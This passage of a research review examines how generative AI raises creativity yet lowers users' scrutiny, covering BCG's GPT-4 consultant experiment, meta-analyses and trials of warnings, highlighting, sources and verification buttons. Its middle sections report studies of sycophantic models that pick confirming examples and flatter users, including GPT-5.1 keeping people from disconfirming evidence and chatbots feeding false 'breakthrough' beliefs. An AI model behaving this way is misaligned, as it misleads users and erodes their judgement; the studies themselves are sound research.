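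On the brand task, an average of 65% of consultants with GPT-4 were correct, compared with 84% of those without it. The loss appears as 19% in some accounts and 23% in others because the difference is 19 percentage points, or 23% in relative terms.

These errors were avoidable, since the consultants had the interviews and most of those working alone found the answer. But about two-thirds of the consultants with GPT-4 also got it right. The results don't show whether the others skipped the interviews or read them and still found GPT-4 more convincing. In its own account of the experiment, BCG says many participants in informal conversations described GPT-4's reasoning as very convincing.

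The overview included a warning about relying on GPT-4 for this kind of problem and an example of its reasoning going wrong. Consultants who received the overview still did worse than those who had GPT-4 without it (60% versus 71%). BCG wonders whether the training made them overconfident, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.08).

The consultants used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and newer models may well solve the case.

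### Copied text and similar ideas

BCG also reports that the ideas of consultants with GPT-4 were 41% less diverse than those of consultants without it. Editing GPT-4's text restored little of the lost variety, but writers in Jo and Raghavan's study restored much of it when they edited a newer model's drafts.

Consultants who kept more of GPT-4's text tended to get higher grades on the shoe task. Each 10% departure from its draft went with a drop of about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking. BCG did not assign the amount of editing at random, so the consultants who changed more may have differed in other ways. But the result suggests how creativity and credulity could be linked without either causing the other. A consultant who usually accepts the model's draft would do well on the shoe task and badly on the brand task, so creative gains and missed errors would go together.

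### What separate groups can show

No consultant did both main tasks, so the experiment can't show a trade-off within a person. But the researchers assigned consultants to the tasks at random, so the two groups should be similar, and combining their results narrows the possibilities.

BCG says that about 90% of consultants improved on the shoe task with GPT-4. On the brand task, GPT-4 must have turned a correct answer into a wrong one for at least 19%. If 19 out of 100 typical consultants were misled this way, at least nine of them would also improve on the shoe task, because only ten of the 100 wouldn't. If improving and being misled were unrelated, about 17 of the 19 would improve. The experiment can't show whether the actual number is nine, 17 or 19, so it can't show whether people who improve are more or less likely than others to be misled.

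The 90% figure also seems to come from comparing the consultants' shoe proposals with proposals for a new drink they had written earlier without AI. Some consultants may have improved because of practice, or because they found shoes easier.

BCG reports larger effects for less proficient consultants on both tasks, but it ranked each group on a different first task, so the results don't show that the same people gain and lose the most. A consultant who is weak at inventing drinks may be good at analysing sales. Regression to the mean also exaggerates the gains of the weakest consultants.

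Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI's exceptional performance on neighbouring tasks may mislead people. This is close to the causal reading of the claim, that the manager skipped the table because her morning had gone so well. Their experiment doesn't test that reading, because the consultants who chose a brand had not used GPT-4 to develop a shoe.

### Creation and decisions in earlier research

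A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues seems to show the same contrast on a larger scale. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and July 2023, mostly with non-generative AI. According to MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, combinations of people and AI did worse on decision-making tasks and better on content-creation tasks.

"Worse" here means worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, people with AI did better than people without it. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues count this as a loss of four points, although AI improved people's accuracy by 14 points. People with AI did worse than the AI alone because they overrode it at the wrong times, which doesn't suggest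 credulity. In another experiment, people were better than the AI at classifying birds (81% against 73%) and reached 90% with its help.

The evidence on creation tasks is also thin, since only about a tenth of the research examined them. MIT Sloan quotes the researchers as saying that the average effect for these tasks was positive and significantly greater than the effect for decision tasks, but that doesn't establish that the effect was significantly greater than zero. The meta-analysis also compares experiments with different participants, so, like the BCG experiment, it can't show whether the people who gain on one kind of task lose on the other.

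### From making to judging

If the same people do gain creativity and lose scrutiny, one possible reason is that a model changes the work they do. A manager who designs a jar herself has to work out how the lid opens, what the jar will cost and who might buy it. If she picks a jar from a model's list, most of those decisions are already made.

*What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* (Saharan, Saharan et al., 2026) argues that people learn to judge work by struggling to make it. A designer learns to tell good layouts from bad ones by sketching a layout, seeing that it doesn't work and redrawing it. On this view, a model could improve someone's work while weakening the judgement they need to assess it.

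This position paper has no experiment of its own. It includes the objection that writing instructions for a model also forces people to clarify what they want. It cites a 2024 study by McGuire and colleagues in which people were less creative when they revised an AI draft than when they wrote something themselves, unless the researchers presented the work as co-creation. The BCG consultants did better with GPT-4 than without it, and best when they changed its draft least. How much becoming an editor harms people's work therefore seems to depend on the task and the quality of the draft.

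The evidence about learning is better. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of what people can do after using AI. In a randomised study, 52 software developers learned to use a new programming library. Those who had AI help averaged about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others. An observational study examined colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found adenomas, a type of growth, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before AI assistance became routine and in 22.4% afterwards.

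A developer who knows less about the library will probably miss more errors in generated code. But AI does not always reduce learning. In another study the review describes, access to generative AI raised undergraduates' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains lasted a week and were larger for students who had AI explain concepts than for those who had it write for them.

Months without practice could make someone worse at catching errors, but that can't explain why the consultants made more errors within a single session, when they still had the skills they arrived with.

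### When polish passes for quality

A model's fluent writing might make ideas look better and errors harder to see. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had BCG consultants and business students grade the coherence of each recommendation in the brand task without telling them which brand was correct. Among the consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3 out of 10. Those with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher after statistical adjustment, or around 7. Consultants who chose the right brand without AI averaged only 6.0. A director who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would often have preferred a wrong one written with GPT-4 to a right one written without it.

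The size of this gap is uncertain because only about 20 of the unassisted consultants chose the wrong brand. The two groups also differ, because many of the consultants who chose the wrong brand with GPT-4 would have chosen the right one alone, and these consultants may have been better writers to begin with.

Polish could connect the two effects only if it raised creativity ratings as well as reducing checking. The evidence that it raises ratings is weak. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite students' product ideas in its own style, customers were barely more willing to buy the products. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that adjusting for spelling and grammar errors hardly changed the gain in quality.

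The coherence ratings don't show whether polished writing makes users check less, because the graders were not the people using GPT-4. To test this, an experimenter could give all participants the same wrong reading of the sales table, written as a finished paragraph for half of them and as rough notes for the rest, and record who opens the table.

### Agreeable models and growing confidence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users, which often makes its answers less accurate. It could link creativity to credulity directly, because a person who develops an idea with a model may also ask the model whether the idea is good.

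Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that even someone who reasons perfectly can be misled by such a model. Their analysis uses Bayes' rule for revising a belief:

belief in a rule after an example ∝ belief before × probability of the example if the rule is true

Suppose the manager sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to guess the rule behind them. She thinks "even numbers that rise by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. One in ten of the sequences that fit the broad rule also fits the narrow one. She tells the model that she suspects the narrow rule, and it shows her 8-10-12. This sequence is ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, so her confidence rises from 50% to 91%. A second such sequence raises it to 99%.

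The model chose its examples to match her guess and could have shown her the same sequences under either rule, so they are not evidence about which rule is true. Her reasoning would be correct if the model had chosen them independently of her guess. If everyone names the narrow or the broad rule in proportion to how likely they think it is, individuals become more certain, but the average belief in each rule stays the same, so the group gets no closer to the truth.

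Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and GPT-5.1. Participants tried to guess the rule behind sequences of three numbers, which was that all three were even. In each of three rounds, they stated their best guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They received a new sequence after each of the first two guesses.

| How the model chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
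|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions about choosing them | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as a model told to confirm people's guesses. Most of the difference in confidence comes from the people who saw random sequences, whose confidence fell by 57 points, whereas the uninstructed model raised confidence by only five. The model's main effect was to keep people from seeing evidence that would have made them less confident in their guesses.

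Batista and Griffiths told the model to praise another group of participants enthusiastically, and 11.8% of that group found the rule. That is no worse than the 5.9% with the uninstructed model, so the choice of examples probably mattered more than flattery. Differences in who finished may also have contributed to the result, since 16% of participants who saw random sequences gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the model confirmed.

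Solving a five-minute number puzzle is also very different from developing a product idea or a scientific theory. Batista and Griffiths cite two 2025 studies that are closer to everyday conversation. Rathje and colleagues found that brief chats with a sycophantic model made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and that people rated themselves as more intelligent afterwards. Cheng and colleagues found that people who had discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In both studies, people preferred or trusted the sycophantic model more.

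Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared a standard model with one instructed to be objective and two instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees. Participants' confidence in their opinions rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, but the rise did not differ significantly between the models. Sycophancy mainly affected how participants felt about the conversation. They rated the most sycophantic model at 4.47 for respect and the objective one at 3.66.

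*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) had people make economic choices, such as how much money to share with a stranger, and asked how certain they were that the choice was best for them. Riva and colleagues report that, across 1,500 participants and 30 tasks, talking to the model brought people with opposite initial leanings closer together, even though the model was measurably sycophantic. These conversations also improved accuracy on tasks with an objective answer. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the convergence.

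The results may be mixed because an agreeable model can still provide useful information. It may praise the manager's plan and then mention a competitor she hadn't considered. Batista and Griffiths' participants could learn about the rule only from the model's examples, so they couldn't discover a mistake when those examples all fit their guess. If this explanation is right, researchers should record which facts a model leaves out as well as how warmly it agrees.

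None of these experiments measured whether people became more creative. They show that a model can make people surer of a guess or an opinion under some conditions, but they don't show that people with better ideas become less careful.

### False breakthroughs and real ones

The most serious cases involve people who become convinced, over hours or days of conversation, that they have discovered something important. Batista and Griffiths write that users often report this feeling. They cite an April 2025 Reddit discussion titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis" and a June 2025 New York Times article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling". Such accounts establish that the problem exists, but not how common it is or how many of the people would have developed similar beliefs without a chatbot.

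Some of the breakthroughs people make with AI are real. In 2026, AI systems helped solve several long-open problems in mathematics, so treating every surprising claim as a delusion would be a mistake. Mathematicians could check the proofs of those results without relying on the model's assessment of their importance.

A model's praise is a poor substitute for such a check. Suppose one in 1,000 of the theories that users bring to a model is a real breakthrough, and the model praises 99% of the real ones and 95% of the others. Praise then raises the chance that a theory is real only from 0.100% to 0.104%. A user who becomes nearly certain is far more confident than the evidence justifies, provided she had reason to know that the model praises almost everything. If she didn't, she may have drawn a sensible conclusion from misleading information.

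### A study of both effects in the same people

To find out whether creative gains and lost scrutiny go together, a researcher has to measure both in each participant. The kitchenware company could ask each employee to attend two sessions a week apart, one with the model and one without, in random order. In each session, the employee would propose a product for a given market and then answer questions about a sales table. A random half of the employees would get one set of markets and tables with the model, and the other half would get that set without it, so that neither condition had easier material.

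In the session with the model, it would offer an answer to every question about the table. Most of these would be right, but the researcher would plant errors in some of them. Judges who didn't know how anyone had worked would rate the products, and the software would log whether employees opened the table before answering. Each person would then have two main scores:

creative gain = rating of product with the model − rating without it

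accuracy loss = share correct without the model − share correct when the model is wrong

If the manager's products score 5.0 without the model and 6.5 with it, her creative gain is 1.5. If she answers 90% of the questions correctly alone and 60% when the model is wrong, her accuracy loss is 0.3. To detect underreliance, the researcher would also need her results on questions where the model is right.

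These scores don't show how she used the model, so the researcher should also save the conversations and measure how much of the model's text each person kept. That would show whether a habit of accepting the model's drafts accounts for both scores.

A correlation between gain and loss wouldn't show what caused it, so the company would also need the experiment described earlier, in which a random half of the employees receive strong product ideas and the rest receive ordinary ones. The researcher would calculate the correlation separately within each half, so that the quality of the supplied ideas didn't distort it. The researcher would also tell only some employees in each half how often the model misreads tables.

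| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Average creativity and average errors both rise, but the two scores are unrelated | The model has two separate effects |
| People with larger gains also lose more accuracy, but strong ideas don't reduce checking | Something else, such as a habit of accepting drafts, causes both |
| Strong ideas reduce checking only among people who don't know the model's error rate | People infer from good ideas that the model reads tables well |
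| Strong ideas reduce checking even among people who know the error rate | The creative gain itself makes people less careful |
| People with larger gains lose less accuracy | Careful users benefit more from the model |

Existing evidence doesn't clearly favour any of these. BCG's results on copied text suggest that habit could produce a positive correlation between creativity and credulity. Sun and colleagues found that the benefits of ChatGPT were clearer among employees who monitored their own thinking, which suggests a negative one.

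### Why noisy scores hide the link

Even if the link exists, a study can easily miss it, because a score calculated by subtraction is less reliable than the scores it comes from. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people instead of chance. When two scores vary equally and have the same reliability, the reliability of the difference between them is:

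(reliability of each score − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

Suppose creativity ratings have a reliability of 0.8, which is good, and ratings with and without the model correlate at 0.6 because creative people do well either way. The creative gain, which is the difference between the two ratings, then has a reliability of (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Subtracting one rating from the other removes much of the stable difference between people but keeps the chance errors from both sessions.

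Unreliable scores make a correlation look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of gain × reliability of loss)

If the true correlation is 0.4 and both scores have a reliability of 0.5, the researcher should expect to observe 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The number of people required for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately:

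n = [2.8 / (½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)))]² + 3

Detecting a correlation of 0.4 takes about 47 people, and detecting one of 0.2 takes about 194. If researchers recruited 50 people because they expected a correlation of 0.4, but the true correlation was 0.2, they would probably find nothing significant and might wrongly conclude that creativity and credulity are unrelated.

Giving every employee twice as many tasks of each kind would raise the reliability of both difference scores from 0.5 to 0.67 and the expected correlation to 0.27, so the study would need about 109 people instead of 194. Accuracy loss is the harder score to improve because the planted errors have to be fairly rare. If one answer in five is wrong, an employee must answer 40 questions to encounter eight errors. The researcher could spread the questions over several short sessions, which would also reduce the influence of a single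 bad day. An employee who was tired in her only session with the model might propose a dull product and miss several errors, which would make people with small creative gains look more credulous than they are.

The causal test needs even more people. If 50% of those who receive strong ideas open the sales table, compared with 60% of those who receive ordinary ones, and each person encounters only one planted error, the researcher needs about 385 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. BCG assigned about that many people to each of its tasks, but divided them among three conditions.

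## Testing ways to make users check more

If the kitchenware company finds that its staff miss most of the model's errors, it could put a warning under every answer, make staff give their own answer before seeing the model's, or link each answer to the figures behind it. A remedy works if staff follow fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. The company also needs to measure how much time the remedy takes and whether it makes the staff's ideas worse.

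### How a harmful warning can look successful

In an invented example, the manager receives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. The company first tries a general warning that the model makes mistakes, then replaces it with a link from each answer to the relevant row of the sales table.

| | No remedy | Warning | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers followed (out of 20) | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Right answers rejected (out of 80) | 8 | 26 | 8 |
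| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 76 | 64 | 82 |

The warning cut overreliance by 38%, but the manager also rejected 18 more right answers, so she made fewer correct decisions than before. She was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (her d′ stayed at about 0.45), so the warning had only made her more reluctant to accept any answer. The link prevented just as many errors without making her reject more right answers.

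The warning prevents six errors but leads users to reject 18 right answers, so it would still be worth having if following an error does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. The company can work this out only if its trial includes right answers as well as wrong ones. *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) warns that remedies for overreliance can backfire and advises companies to test them with users.

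### Answering or waiting first

People may examine advice more carefully if they have already thought about the question. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three interface features, called cognitive forcing functions, intended to make people think first. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to detect the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

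When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing function. Forcing functions raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people without any AI picked the right one in 49% of the same meals, so the forcing functions restored less than half of the lost accuracy.

Across all the meals, accuracy was almost the same with the forcing functions (57%) as without them (56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that accuracy on the meals it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. The forcing functions therefore seem to have made people reject some correct suggestions along with the wrong ones.

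The researchers also concluded that the benefits went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. This held for the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. On meals the AI got wrong, success rose from 2% to 11% among these people and from 3% to 6% among the rest, a difference that could be chance. But both groups improved similarly at spotting the high-carbohydrate ingredient (by 21 and 17 percentage points).

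When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. So a company that chose a design by asking users which they preferred could easily pick the wrong one.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and implicit answers

Bo and colleagues tested three remedies with GPT-4o and scored responses to right and wrong advice separately. Besides estimating the contents of jars, their 400 participants answered two difficult reasoning questions from a law-school admission test. Everyone answered alone before seeing any advice, so even the comparison group had a forcing function. The researchers then randomly gave each person one of four versions of the advice. On the reasoning questions, the results were:

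| Version | What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | An answer and a short argument for it | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | The same text and a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Highlighting | The same text, with words the model was unsure of in pink or red | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Implicit answer | An argument that never names the answer it supports | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

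Only the disclaimer made participants follow wrong advice less often without also making them follow right advice less often, and it took them little extra time. But the evidence for it is thin. Neither follow rate changed significantly by itself, and the ratio between the two only just differed from the comparison group's (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues made 36 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so about two would be expected to reach significance by chance even if none of the remedies had any effect. The disclaimer also didn't significantly improve this ratio in the jar task, and people may stop noticing a message that appears under every answer.

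Highlighting and implicit answers had effects more like those of the invented warning. Both significantly reduced how much wrong advice people followed. People also followed less of the right advice, though those drops could be due to chance. In the jar task, the implicit version left out the final step of the calculation. The share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. Participants who saw this version also spent much longer on the advice, and some may have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

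### Colour-coded confidence in search

Highlighting worked much better in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). Participants chose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. People with the model took about half as long as those with ordinary search and did equally well on four easy comparisons. On the fifth, the model often got one car's cargo space wrong because it gave the figure with the rear seats up. Only 47% of people with the model chose correctly on that comparison, compared with 93% of people with ordinary search.

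Of the 51 people using the model, 30 searched only once on the fifth comparison, and 23 of those 30 got a wrong answer and accepted it. Most of the 23 had pasted in the whole question. Nobody who got a wrong answer searched again to check it. Both groups rated their tool about equally reliable.

The second experiment gave 120 people a search tool based on GPT-3 and randomly split them into three equal groups. One group saw numbers in plain text. Another saw a number in green if the model had given it a probability above 50% and in red otherwise. The third group's tool used only the red. On the difficult comparison, 26% of people answered correctly with plain text, 58% with both colours and 53% with red alone. Accuracy on the easy comparisons was similar in all three groups. The colours worked mainly by prompting people to search again, which took some extra time.

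This was close to a best case for highlighting because the researchers had given the model the true measurements for everything except the first search in the difficult comparison. Red numbers therefore appeared mostly where the model was wrong, and a second search could use the correct figures. In ordinary use, a model may give a wrong number with high confidence and repeat it when the user searches again.

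The two studies also highlighted different things. In one, people who saw a red number knew exactly what to look up. Bo and colleagues highlighted words in an argument, and a model can be uncertain about a word because several others would do equally well. For the kitchenware company, colouring doubtful sales figures looks more promising than colouring doubtful phrases, if the colours do mark errors. The company can test this beforehand without participants by checking how many red and green figures match the table.

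### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Explanations might help users catch errors, because a bad argument could reveal that an answer is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people and eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person received four right and four wrong answers from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

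| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without an explanation or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers and made people less curious. Participants said they were likely to ask a follow-up question about 71% of right answers that had neither an explanation nor sources, but only 28% of those with an explanation. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

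Which version is best depends on how often the model is right. In the experiment, where half the model's answers were wrong, people got 53% of the questions right with sources alone and 48% with explanations alone. If they behaved the same way with a model that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 71% with sources alone, 75% with explanations alone and 77% with both.

Links also do little if people don't open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the model was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Most of them still got the question wrong, although the linked pages generally contained accurate, relevant information.

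Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When shown these three explanations, people agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the other nine. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier. But the result suggests that people can use an explanation to catch an error when the explanation contradicts itself.

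### Why results on explanations conflict

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

Suppose the manager thinks that one in 20 of the model's answers is wrong, and that following a wrong one would mean an hour of rework. A check that is certain to reveal an error then saves her three minutes on average. If finding the right figures in the sales table takes ten minutes, she has little reason to look. An explanation that identifies the two rows to compare might cut this to 30 seconds, which makes the check worthwhile. An explanation that shoppers increasingly prefer websites doesn't make the check any faster, but it makes the answer sound more plausible, so she is even less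 likely to look.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance. In harder mazes, where checking the AI's explanation took much less effort than finding the way out alone, explanations reduced overreliance, and those that were easier to understand reduced it more. Paying participants more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

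This account also fits Kim and colleagues' results. Most of their explanations added facts that participants couldn't easily verify, whereas dividing 213 by 430 takes a few seconds. But almost any result can fit if researchers decide afterwards which checks were easy. They should measure the effort of checking first, for example by telling people there is an error and timing how long they take to find it with each kind of explanation.

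### Evidence on the same page

Checking is easier still if people don't have to leave the page. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess a language model's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Each verdict came with the model's certainty, as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the evidence. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third read neither.

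| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used right or wrong verdicts, so explaining the model's uncertainty had no detectable benefit. People with explanations opened less of the evidence, but this did not detectably make them worse at judging the verdicts. An explanation may have been an adequate summary of the evidence for some of them.

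The uncertainty explanations came from a method described in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025). The method finds passages where the claim and the evidence agree or conflict, then has the model describe how each passage affected its certainty. Twelve raters preferred these explanations to those from a simpler method about two-thirds of the time. But some of Warren and colleagues' participants found them confusing. The windmill explanation quoted a sentence as making the model more certain, then part of the same sentence as making it less certain.

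Both studies are part of Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which distinguishes whether people find an explanation understandable, whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, and whether it helps people achieve their goal. The twelve raters' preferences concern whether explanations are understandable, but a company choosing a remedy needs evidence about whether they help people achieve their goal.

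Participants were much more willing to look at evidence than those in Kim and colleagues' study. Across all three groups, 64% opened both boxes for every claim. Placing the evidence on the page probably helped, but these participants were also specifically asked to assess the model's verdicts. Every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it improved their decisions. That would require a fourth group without the boxes.

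### Verification buttons

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a button for checking an answer makes people more sceptical. They told 477 participants that the study was a trial of a new health assistant, which then gave them false information. Each participant had no way to verify it, an icon warning that it might be wrong, a button they could click to check it, or a button they had to click before continuing. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and the icon alone was not enough to lower it. Nearly half of the people who could choose whether to click did so.

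People who choose to click may already be suspicious, so a company should compare everyone who has the button with everyone who doesn't. Liao and Sundar showed participants only false information, so their experiment can't distinguish a button that helps people spot errors from one that makes them doubt everything. If the button also raised trust in correct answers, that would be much stronger evidence that it works.

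### Conversations that discourage checking

Some features that make a model more pleasant to use may also make people more credulous, and may need a separate remedy. Liao and Sundar also varied how conversational the assistant was, and people found its false information more credible when it was chattier. Yazan (2026) likewise found that a warm style made people agree more with a chatbot's wrong answers, even though they could search the web. In that study, whether people checked depended mainly on their prior views of chatbots, such as how much they trusted them, rather than on the answer itself. Consulting further AI sources predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web search did not. A button or link may therefore do little for the people who most need to check.

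Clarifying questions can have a similar effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as planning a trip or choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Everyone received one good recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement, such as a budget.

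People who had answered the questions were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept an error in the part of the decision they had been asked about. For example, if the assistant had asked whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, they more often missed that the installation would come too late. Their general trust in the assistant had not changed.

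The questions may still be worthwhile, because they help a model tailor its answers to the user. But a company that adds them should test whether people catch fewer errors as a result. It could also have the assistant list the user's requirements beside the finished recommendation, so that the two are easier to compare.

### Whether the effect lasts

Most of these trials lasted less than an hour, and a remedy that works for one session may not work for a year. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real or fake and discussing them with an AI system. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% while they had its help, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3%. Some of the fall could be due to participants losing interest, which a comparison group without the AI would help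 to rule out. Still, the result shows why a company should repeat its test after several weeks, keeping the remedy for some staff and removing it for others.

### The missing test of creative work

None of these trials measured creative output. Even the participants who planned trips had to meet fixed requirements, and the researchers examined whether they noticed errors, not whether their plans were original.

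Prompting people to check could make their creative work worse if they discard unusual ideas before developing them. The manager might have dropped her forearm-operated jar if she had immediately been asked for evidence that anyone wanted one. But prompting could also help by making people rely less on the model's first suggestions. In Jo and Raghavan's experiments, participants who were paid for originality copied less of the model's text and produced more varied work.

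One possible compromise is to let people generate ideas without interruption and prompt them to check only afterwards. To test this, the company could randomly assign 430 employees to four groups and ask them all to develop product ideas with the model for 20 minutes, then spend another 20 minutes turning their best idea into a proposal with sales figures. A prompt would ask the employee to open the source for a particular claim.

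| Group | Prompts while generating ideas | Prompts while writing the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| No prompts | No | No |
| Afterwards only | No | Yes |
| Throughout | Yes | Yes |
| Ideas only | Yes | No |

Judges who didn't know which group each idea came from would rate the ideas employees had after the first 20 minutes, and researchers would score how varied each group's ideas were. In the second stage, the model would give some right and some wrong readings of the sales table, and the software would record which ones employees checked and which they followed. The researchers would also record how long employees spent checking and judge the finished proposals, in case checking took time away from developing the idea.

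Waiting to check is also risky because people may become attached to an idea before they discover that it rests on a mistake. The researchers could plant a false claim in the first stage, such as that no existing jar opens with one arm, and see whether it still appears in the proposal. If it appears more often in the "afterwards only" group than in the "throughout" group, the delay has a drawback even if the ideas are better.

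Prompts in the second stage can't affect ideas that employees have already submitted, so the researchers can measure the effect of first-stage prompts on ideas by comparing all 215 people who had them with the 215 who didn't. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.27 standard deviations, which is as large as the average creative gain in Holzner and colleagues' meta-analysis. Detecting a loss half that size would take about four times as many people. The company should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept, and call the prompts harmless only if the confidence interval excludes any larger loss.
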